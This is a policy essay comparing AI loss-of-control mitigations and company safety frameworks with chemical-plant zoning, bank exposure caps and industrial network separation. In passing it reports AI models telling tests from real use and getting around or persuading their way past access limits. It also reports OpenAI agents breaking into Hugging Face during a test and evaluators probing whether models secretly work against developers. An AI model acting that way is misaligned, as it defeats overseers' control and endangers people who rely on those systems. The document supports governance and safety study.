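Tests can also miss capabilities altogether. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

Apollo Research therefore starts much as the rules for explosives do. It asks planners to assume that the system malfunctions or pursues the wrong goals, and then limit the damage through three things outside the model.

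**Deployment context** is the setting a system works in and its task there. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army poses little danger compared with one that helps select targets. Stix and colleagues treat a context as high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe damage and could spread to other systems before anyone could respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

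**Affordances** are the means of action available to a system, such as an internet connection or an email account. A system that can create cloud accounts and manage passwords may be able to give itself more computing power or wider access. The operator should consider everything each affordance makes possible and provide only those the task needs.

**Permissions** determine what the system may do with its affordances. An agent with access to a social media site might be allowed to read posts but not publish them. Stix and colleagues apply the computer-security principle of least privilege, granting only the permissions a task requires. They want operators to repeat the whole assessment regularly, and whenever the risks change.

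They show how this works for an agent that manages someone's email:

| The agent would have | What could go wrong | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | It opens up many actions the task does not need | Remove it |
| Permission to delete emails | The user loses messages for good | Let the agent archive them instead |
| Access to all the user's files | It attaches a confidential file | Share one folder that only the user can fill |
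| Access to every email | It leaks private messages | Show it only the current conversation |
| Access to the calendar | It reveals private appointments | Show it only free and busy times |
| Permission to download attachments | It downloads malware | Allow only small files of safer types, or none |

The agent could still read and answer emails, but it would be less useful, because it would know nothing about earlier conversations.

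*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026) adapts the idea to military and intelligence work. The analyst starts with multiple-choice questions about a mission, lists the affordances and permissions that an AI system would need to act on each wrong answer, and removes those that the correct action doesn't require. In one example, withdrawing two permissions stops the system from overclassifying information and from leaking secrets to someone without clearance. The method covers only mistakes that the question-writers thought of, much as a chemical plant's safety distance depends on planning for the right accident.

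Stix and colleagues expect the limits to weaken over time. More capable systems will be more useful with wider access, so companies and governments will be under pressure to grant it. Future systems may also persuade people to give them more access, or get around the limits. Stix and colleagues predict that society will eventually enter a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI system has enough ability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. They think a loss of control would then eventually be very likely, since nobody can prove that a system will never malfunction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of the work, describes every change in a system's abilities or access as another "roll of the dice".

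That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because any accident with a constant chance above zero will happen eventually, including the bursting of a chlorine tank. The yearly chance is what matters. A yearly chance of 1% adds up to about 63% over a century, while one of 0.01% adds up to about 1%. Stix and colleagues do not estimate the chance, so their argument supports having limits but can't be used to decide how strict they should be.

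### How the substitutes compare with an empty field

The substitutes have the four properties of an empty field only in part:

| | Limit on reach | Limit on dependence | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without anyone acting | Yes, if the connection does not exist | Yes | No, people have to use the time |
| Can be calculated in advance | Only for direct connections | Roughly, if customers disclose which model they use | Poorly, because it depends on competitors |
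| Independent of the operator | Rarely | Partly, if customers keep an alternative | Partly, if a government controls the chips |
| Slow and visible to remove | No | Partly, because large customers take time to switch | No |

How a limit is built can matter more than what it limits. Removing a network cable blocks that connection even if the software fails, while a rule that a person must approve every payment works only as long as that person is attentive. If the approval screen runs on a system that the agent can change, a fault in that system may disable the screen too.

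Independent limits are hard to set for AI because the company that runs a system usually sets its limits too. A chemical company doesn't own the houses beyond its fence, and a council decides whether anyone may build more. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a limit that somebody else controls, such as a bank's cap on the size of payments, whichever agent requests them. The cap would hold even if the agent's developer had made a mistake.

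An administrator can remove a limit on an AI agent in seconds by widening its permissions, and outsiders would not see the change. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control over who uses that model. Where houses have spread up to a chemical plant, public authorities can at least buy them, as they have in France.

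## Do AI companies' safety plans, or the laws about them, limit exposure?

The companies that build frontier AI set most of the limits on it themselves and describe them in safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI testing organisation METR, lists capability thresholds among the features the frameworks share. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds new protections.

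Most of those protections are safeguards on the model, which change what it does but not how many people or systems it can reach. Anthropic, for example, runs filters that block help with making biological weapons. Anyone who finds a way around the filters can share it with all the model's users. If one user in a million would then try to do serious harm, a model with 10 million users would have about ten such people, while a model open to 5,000 vetted scientists would probably have none.

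### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It has four thresholds:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapons.
- A model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones.
- AI systems that people rely on heavily, and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
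- Models could do the work of all Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress could double its pace, probably because of automated research.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. To guard against known weapons, it plans to keep its filters, exempt only trusted users from them, and pay people who report ways to bypass them. It wants every frontier developer to make a "strong argument" that its models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

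Only the sabotage threshold depends partly on exposure. A company could cross it without changing the model, by giving the model access to more systems, just as a chemical plant becomes more dangerous when houses go up beside it. Crossing the threshold does not require the company to remove that access. Anthropic recommends making an argument that the AI systems will not commit sabotage, and restricting what they can do inside the company is one way to support that argument.

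Earlier versions committed Anthropic not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has promised to delay in only two situations, both involving models that cross the research threshold. Either Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or it has strong evidence that every competitor with one has strong safety measures. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic has not promised to wait if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is perhaps the most likely situation.

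Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if only careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI thinks it is better for Anthropic to be honest about this than to make commitments it would not keep, but says the net effect depends on how Anthropic applies the new policy and how other companies react.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

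OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a model it rates High. A model it rates Critical needs them even during development, and OpenAI committed to halt development until it had specified those safeguards.

OpenAI lists some exposure limits in an appendix, including identity checks, gradual release to wider groups, caps on how much one customer can use a model, and restricted permissions for agents. It offers these as examples and warns against reading them as a checklist.

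In August 2026, while developing a model called Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September but reserved its full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. This limited exposure, but OpenAI chose the limit itself.

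The breach in that headline happened in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test. OpenAI has since tightened its practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release to customers. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. This limits exposure, but mainly in research. As a model gets wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's good behaviour and on controls in the software around it.

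OpenAI also wants companies to document a frontier training run's safety before continuing it, if the run uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* bases this on the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that operators in other dangerous industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability is harder to predict than an aircraft or a reactor.

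### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Version 3.1, from April, added lower levels for risks that are significant but not severe. Tests are supposed to alert the company before a model reaches a critical level, so it can prepare a response. The company releases a model at a critical level only after an internal body reviews a safety case and judges the remaining risk acceptable.

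Google DeepMind does consider exposure when it judges that risk, because a small private release may be much less dangerous than a large public one. A release to a few trusted testers may even go ahead without the usual assessment. However, the framework sets no limit on the size of a release. It calls for another capability assessment when the model becomes meaningfully more capable, so a public model could grow from one million users to 100 million without one. The company may update its risk assessment as it monitors the model, but it decides when.

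The three frameworks compare as follows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four thresholds, one partly based on reliance and access | High or Critical capability in three areas | Critical levels, and lower levels for some risks |
| Action | Safeguards and regular risk reports, with delay promised in two situations | Safeguards before release, or during development if Critical | Safeguards, security and internal review before release |
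| Cap by sector, users or running agents | None | None | None |
| Final decision | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | Chief executive or a delegate, whom the board may overrule | Internal governance body |

### The operator's report as the last line of defence

A chemical company, like an AI company, writes its own safety report. In Britain, though, the regulator draws the zones around the plant and the council decides what anyone may build in them, so a mistake in the report is not enough by itself to get a school built next to the tank. An AI company not only writes the report but also judges whether the risk is acceptable and decides how many people get the model.

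The checks inside the companies are weaker than a council's refusal. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a delegate appoints its members, and the chief executive can decide without the group. Anthropic requires an outside review of its risk reports only when a model crosses the research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The reviewers may publish their criticism but cannot block a release. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk calls the new governance section thin and finds that Google DeepMind still relies on its own judgment, with limited outside accountability.

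### What the American laws require

GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. This helps explain why those laws mostly require a company to have a plan and don't set limits of their own.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must also publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The developer must describe in its framework how it uses outside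 assessors, but the law does not require it to hire any.

SB 53 doesn't let any official limit a model's users or keep it out of a sector. But it can make a company's own limits enforceable, because the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its framework. If a company promised in its framework to run no more than 10,000 agents at once and ran 20,000, California could take it to court. But the company could change the promise if it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

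New York and Illinois have followed with the RAISE Act and SB 315. In 2025 the New York legislature passed a version of RAISE that banned large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish and follow a framework, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The ban would have come closer than anything else in either law to refusing planning permission, although the developer would still have judged the risk first.

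A state can also sue, as California did in November 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit may change how a company behaves, but it comes after the incidents, whereas a council decides whether to allow a building before anyone lives in it.

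### The European Commission's power to restrict a model

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, meaning they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. Providers must test such models, reduce the risks and keep the models secure. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet these requirements, and companies may sign it or show that they comply in another way. Signatories write a safety framework, send the Commission a report on each model, and normally bring in independent evaluators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document that matches its practices to the code and to SB 53.

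The code's possible safeguards include limits on exposure, such as opening a model to vetted users first and widening access gradually. If the risk is unacceptable, signatories are to withhold the model or restrict its availability. The provider is the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable, as under the American laws.

Unlike California or New York, though, the EU has an authority that can step in. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. It works in stages:

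1. The Commission's AI Office asks the provider for documents. An independent scientific panel can also alert it to a dangerous model.
2. If the documents are not enough, or the risk needs investigating, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can demand access to it.
3. The office may open a dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding.
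4. Otherwise the Commission can request a restriction. Refusal can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is up to €600 million.

The Commission does not appear to have restricted any model in this way yet. Its power is also narrower than that of British planners, whose permission developers need before building. An AI company can release a model in the EU without the Commission's approval, and a recall cannot retrieve copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

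The Act does consider exposure in one place, when the Commission decides whether a model below the computing threshold poses systemic risk. The Commission looks at how many people use the model, and presumes a high impact once 10,000 business users in the EU have access. Reaching that number can bring extra duties, but it does not stop the provider from adding customers. Separate rules in the Act cover AI in critical infrastructure.

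### The White House accord

In September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and not legally binding.

OpenAI linked the accord to its agreements with four independent assessors, ITPro reports. One of them, Apollo Research, proposed the limits on agents' access and permissions. It will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask to have confidential details removed from the published reports, but not to have findings removed merely because they are unfavourable. Thezvi argues that this arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's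 chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged. The assessors may find dangers that OpenAI missed, but their first assessments cover the models and their safeguards, and no assessor can order OpenAI to serve fewer people.

### Should a public authority decide?

The companies see a role for outsiders. Anthropic thinks it is probably best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Under their proposal, described in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, companies would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI thinks society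 should decide the extent of those limits, but leaves open how anyone would enforce them and what governments would do.

OpenAI's proposed limits apply to the hazard and are hard to measure. The company suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are difficult to compare between laboratories and miss some kinds of improvement. InfoCom reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's own figures. A regulator would find it easier to count the banks that use a model.

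One argument for a public authority is its independence. A company that holds back a model may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and says this was costly and it did not know whether its rivals applied comparable standards. A limit that bound every company would remove much of this disadvantage.

Another is that many of the people at risk have no say. A patient whose hospital goes offline after an AI-assisted attack did not choose the model and may never have used it. People living near a chemical plant are in a similar position, but they can at least vote for the council that decides what can be built around it.

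An authority could also add up the exposure across companies, which no single company has much reason to do. All three frameworks let a company take its rivals' models into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind may conclude that its own model adds little risk because a similar one is already available. Five companies could each correctly reason this way and together give far more people access to a dangerous capability than any of them would have accepted alone. British planners face the same problem when a large housing scheme is submitted as many small applications.

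The main objection is that officials lack the expertise. Even Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and a regulator would depend on the companies for much of its information. However, limiting exposure takes less technical knowledge than judging a model. Britain's inspectors count the people around a proposed reactor site without considering the reactor's design. A regulator could ask how many hospitals would fail together if they all relied on one model. It would still have to decide how many is too many, which is partly a political choice.

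Speed is a more serious problem. OpenAI started the release less than four weeks after its warning about Astra. The NRC's proposal on reactor zones was apparently still not final more than four months after the agency announced it. A regulator that had to approve every model would cause long delays or approve most of them with little scrutiny. It could instead set standing limits and examine only requests to exceed them, much as the British regulator's software gives standard advice on most planning applications.

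Limits also have drawbacks even when they work. A cap on users might keep a good diagnostic tool from a rural clinic, or deny a small company the model that would find security flaws in its software before a hacker does. The authority setting the limits might become too cautious, because an official who caused a disaster by allowing too much would probably face an inquiry, while patients who never got the tool would be hard to identify. It could also favour companies with political connections. And a national authority has little power over a foreign open-weight model, so strict limits at home might push users towards models that nobody supervises.

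These objections are strongest against licensing every release and weaker against a power to limit the few deployments in which one failure would reach millions of people, such as a single model that handles payments for most of a country's banks. Such deployments take months to arrange, which gives officials time to act, and the banks could use several models and keep most of the benefit. The EU's figure of 10,000 business users could be a starting point for deciding which deployments to examine, though legislators chose it to identify influential models, not to set a safe level of dependence.

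## Can AI be kept out of critical infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would endanger many people, such as power, water, health care and payments. Governments and operators can limit AI there in three ways. A ban keeps AI out of a task. Conditional use allows it if the developer or operator meets requirements. Separation lets AI run on some parts of a network but blocks it from reaching the parts that control machinery.

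The managers of a town waterworks could forbid AI outright in the equipment that adds chlorine to the water. They could instead let AI set the dose after testing and under supervision, or let it read the dosing records over a link that cannot carry a command back.

### Bans on AI in nuclear launch decisions

Governments have come closest to a ban on AI in the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over that decision. The two countries had not made such a statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) covers the commitment in one sentence, which does not define human control or give either country a way to check on the other.

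Xi and Donald Trump went a little further in Shenzhen in November 2026. By the American account, they agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Neither side has explained how this would work.

American law has a statement of policy on AI in nuclear decisions, but no ban. In the defence act for 2025 (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*), Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's nuclear decisions. In the same passage, Congress welcomed AI in early-warning networks.

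Members of both parties tried in 2023 to ban AI from launching nuclear weapons. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included a ban in its draft of the next defence act, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The ban would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Her bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would also class any use of AI relating to nuclear command and communications as high-consequence.

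Neither ban is law. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the Senate failed to open debate on the defence bill in July. The bill's future was still uncertain after the November elections, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

Even if the committee's ban passes, it will cover only the launch decision. Suppose an AI system in an early-warning network mistakes a satellite launch for a missile attack, and the president has ten minutes to respond. The president still makes the decision, so the military has obeyed the ban, but the decision is based on the system's mistake. Keeping AI out of launch decisions therefore protects people much less if AI also supplies the warnings.

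### Why there are so few bans

Governments want to use AI. The draft bill that contains the launch ban draws heavily on the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which would have the Pentagon "maximize uses" of AI as far as practicable, with human oversight. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 also orders the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026).

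Rivals also have trouble agreeing on what they would give up. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals from a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants protections around energy, finance and health care as well as nuclear command. He also wants the two governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise each could use the phrase for a different degree of autonomy. Neither government has endorsed the proposals, and the US government worries that restraints would slow American technology.

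Checking compliance would be difficult too. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether software or an officer evaluates a radar signal. The wider system of nuclear agreements is also weak. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless suggests that the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons may offer more room for agreement than other AI or nuclear topics.

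That may be because humans already make the launch decision, hardly anyone wants to hand it over, and no company would lose a customer under a launch ban. A ban on AI in power or water would be much more expensive and harder to define. Infrastructure operators have used machine learning and statistical modelling for many years, according to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). A blanket ban on AI in the grid could force operators to remove forecasting software that has worked for a decade.

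### The EU's conditions

The EU's AI Act allows AI in critical infrastructure under certain conditions. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Safety components protect the installation or the people around it. Software that monitors water pressure and warns of a burst main would count. Software used only for cybersecurity would not, and neither would a program that forecasts demand so that the waterworks can buy electricity cheaply, unless its failure could endanger people.

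A system on the list can still fall outside the category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, makes the initial judgement and must document it.

Providers of high-risk systems must:

- manage the system's risks throughout its life
- use suitable training data
- write technical documentation and instructions for customers
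- make the system log events automatically
- design it so that people can oversee it and stop it
- make it accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose

The customer, such as a water company, must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and keep the logs for at least six months. If the system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the authorities must be told within two days. Breaches of these duties carry the same maximum fine as breaches of the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

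For infrastructure, providers assess whether their own systems meet the requirements, and no outside body approves them before sale. A water company could therefore buy a pressure monitor that only its maker has examined.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but less than a week before then, an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, largely because the technical standards companies would use to comply were late. Systems already on the market by the new date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must eventually comply. The Seveso Directive treats refineries that predate it in much the same way.

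The category is a weak exposure limit because it makes each system safer but doesn't cap how many waterworks may use the same one. If one pressure monitor met every requirement and 3,000 waterworks bought it, any flaw the tests had missed would be in all 3,000.

### The 2025 guidance and Montana's law

The conditions in the guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are voluntary. CISA wrote the guidance with agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. It covers operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and generators.

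CISA wants operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. It says large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial settings, because they can invent plausible but false information. It also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, since a problem can grow before anyone notices.

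In an invented example, a company considers AI that predicts the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The company would adopt it only if it cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and if false alarms were rare. But even a fairly accurate AI can raise mostly false alarms when few generators are about to fail. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 are. The AI detects nine of them, but it also raises an alarm for 5% of the 990 healthy ones, which is about 50. Only nine of the roughly 59 alarms are real. An engineer who has checked dozens of healthy machines may stop looking closely, and the human oversight that both CISA and the AI Act rely on will then be mostly nominal.

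Montana's condition is binding but requires very little. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) applies when a critical AI system controls an infrastructure facility in whole or in part. The company deploying the system must write a reasonable risk management policy, taking into account a recognised framework such as the one from the US standards agency NIST. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. According to the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the company writes the policy "after deploying the system". Seveso-style planning, by contrast, would assess the distance to a chlorine tank before residents moved in.

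The original bill was stricter because it required the company to be able to switch off the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The Act's main purpose is to protect private computing from government restrictions, which must serve a "compelling government interest". The Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* lists requiring AI-controlled critical infrastructure facilities to write a risk policy as one of those interests. A state agency that wanted to keep AI out of a power station altogether would probably have to show that no milder measure would protect the public.

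### How engineers divide an industrial network

Engineers have long separated industrial equipment from the internet for reasons unrelated to AI. The international standard IEC 62443 describes how to divide a control system into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, the controlled links between them. At the waterworks, the work would go roughly like this:

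1. **List the equipment.** The engineers record every device and connection, including the laptops that contractors plug in.
2. **Group it into zones.** The office computers form one zone, the control room another and the pump controllers a third. The safety system that cuts off the chlorine in an emergency gets its own zone, so that a fault elsewhere can't disable it.
3. **Define the conduits.** The engineers write down each link that the plant needs and block everything else. If the office needs daily production figures, they allow that one transfer.
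4. **Set a security level for each zone.** The levels run from 1, protection against accidental misuse, to 4, protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources.
5. **Protect the zones and conduits to match.** A firewall may pass only certain messages. A buffer network can hold files for both sides to collect, so that the office and the control room never connect directly.
6. **Check what risk remains.** If it is higher than the company accepts, the engineers add protection, split a zone or remove a link.

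The strictest conduit is a one-way connection, also called a data diode. An optical fibre joins a sending side, which has a light source but no detector, to a receiving side, which has a detector but no light source. Data can leave the protected zone, but no software, however capable, can send anything back through the fibre, because the hardware for it isn't there. Most network software expects a reply to each message, so a computer on each side has to imitate the other side. Engineers also can't repair the pumps remotely through the connection, and the office can't ask for lost data again.

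American nuclear plants use the same idea. Since 2009 the NRC has required operators to protect the digital systems used for safety, security and emergency preparedness from cyberattack. Its guidance describes nested levels, with the safety and security systems in the innermost. Data may flow only outwards from the two innermost levels, and a device farther out may not start communication with one farther in.

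### Where the AI would sit

CISA places AI on the Purdue model, a widely used scheme that ranks industrial equipment by how close it is to the physical process:

| Level | What is there | AI that CISA describes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, pumps | Usually none, but the readings can train AI elsewhere |
| 1 | Controllers for a single process | Small, pre-trained models that spot anomalies or help keep a safe state |
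| 2 | Control-room systems for one process | Models that detect early signs of faulty equipment |
| 3 | Monitoring and records for the whole site | Maintenance forecasts and advice to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Large language models and AI agents |

A large language model at the waterworks would therefore run on the business network. The plant would send the model a copy of its records, but the model would have no standing access to the plant's control systems. The model might calculate that the chlorine dose should rise by 5%, and an operator would decide whether to enter the change at the control desk.

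This arrangement blocks commands from the model but not bad advice. If the operator enters every recommendation without checking it, the model in effect controls the pump. A one-way connection also doesn't restrict AI at level 1, which is already on the protected side.

For AI on the protected side, the size of the equipment can serve as the limit. Suppose the waterworks treats 10 million litres a day with 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, which takes 20 kilograms a day. If the pump can deliver at most 40 kilograms a day, then even a model that runs it at full power all day can't raise the concentration above 4 milligrams per litre, which is below the World Health Organization's guideline of 5. At half the normal flow of water, though, the same pump could produce 8 milligrams per litre, so the engineers would have to size the pump for the lowest flow they expect.

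### AI that is already inside

Nobody has a full count of the AI systems in critical infrastructure, but partial evidence shows that AI is widely used there, mostly for tasks other than direct control of equipment. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) lists uses in materials research, reactor design and maintenance planning. Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian nuclear plant operator, developed a chatbot called ChatOPG with Microsoft. Researchers are also working on reactors that would run with few or no human operators. Verma and Williams found few concrete measures to govern any of this.

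The finance industry has better figures, though they are two years old. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority reported that 75% of the firms they surveyed used AI. Outside suppliers provided about a third of the applications, and only 2% of applications made decisions entirely on their own.

The figures on suppliers support a common objection to any exclusion rule, that AI comes in with other products. Some industrial devices now have AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. A water company that has never decided to use AI could acquire it with a replacement pump controller, along with a new internet connection. CISA advises operators to write contracts that require suppliers to disclose any AI in the product and where the model runs, and that let the operator switch it off. A large utility can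 probably insist on this, but a small town with one possible supplier may have to accept what that supplier offers.

Staff can also bring AI in. Verma and Williams write that researchers and practitioners in the nuclear sector increasingly use generative AI to analyse data and write technical reports, and that this use is poorly documented. An engineer could ask a chatbot at home about a valve and type the answer into a controller the next day, which would carry the chatbot's output past every zone boundary without using the network.

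A rule against using AI would not stop that engineer, because nobody could tell where the answer came from. It would be better to regulate changes to the controller. If a second engineer has to test every change on spare equipment first, the protection works the same way whether the idea came from a chatbot, a manual or a colleague, though it catches only mistakes that the test can reveal.

### How banks limit dependence on one borrower

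Safety zones protect one site at a time. They don't address the risk of many sites depending on the same model, which requires a limit on that dependence. Banks already work under a similar limit, the large-exposure rule, which caps how much a bank can have at risk with any one counterparty.

International standards allow a bank to have at most 25% of its core capital at stake with any one borrower or other party that owes it money. Core capital is, roughly, the shareholders' own money in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank with €40 billion of core capital may therefore have at most €10 billion at stake with one party, and would still have €30 billion if that party repaid nothing. Between the largest global banks the limit is 15%, or €6 billion here, because the failure of one could otherwise bring down others.

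The rule has three further features that matter for AI:

- **Early reporting.** A bank must report exposures from 10% of its core capital, here €4 billion, so supervisors see a concentration before it reaches the limit.
- **Connected borrowers count as one.** Suppose the bank has lent €6 billion to a car maker and €5 billion to a parts company that sells almost everything to that car maker. The bank must add the loans together if the parts company would probably fail with its customer, and €11 billion is over the limit.
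- **Quick correction.** A bank that exceeds the limit must tell its supervisor and bring the exposure back down.

To apply the large-exposure rule, a supervisor needs to know only the amount at stake and the bank's capital, and doesn't have to predict which borrower will fail. The rule is not spatial, but in this respect it resembles the British population test for reactor sites, which doesn't depend on the reactor's design.

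### What a cap on one model would measure

The number of users would be a poor measure for a cap on dependence. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which Microsoft estimated at less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments because the affected machines were in important places. A cap of 25% on each product's share of computers would not have prevented this disruption.

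A better measure would start from the service that people need and ask how much of it would stop. Take a region whose emergency departments treat 1,000 patients a day and could each handle 25% more if they had to. Suppose that departments treating x patients a day can't work without one AI model. If the model fails, the remaining departments have room for 0.25 × (1,000 − x) extra patients. They can take everybody only if

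x ≤ 0.25 × (1,000 − x),

which gives x ≤ 200. The cap would be 20% of the region's patients.

The cap would be higher if the affected departments could do some of the work without the model. If they could still treat half their patients, the other departments would have to take only x/2, and the cap would rise to about 333. So a region with more spare capacity, or with staff who can still work without AI, could safely rely more on one model. Spare capacity plays the same role here as capital does in the bank rule.

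A regulator would also have to decide which models are connected. Five hospital products from five companies may send their questions to the same underlying model, and a cap that counted them as five would not limit reliance on that model. Two different models may run in the same data centre and go offline together. Following the bank rule, the regulator would count systems as one if they would probably fail together. Suppliers would have to disclose what their products run on, which many customers don't know today.

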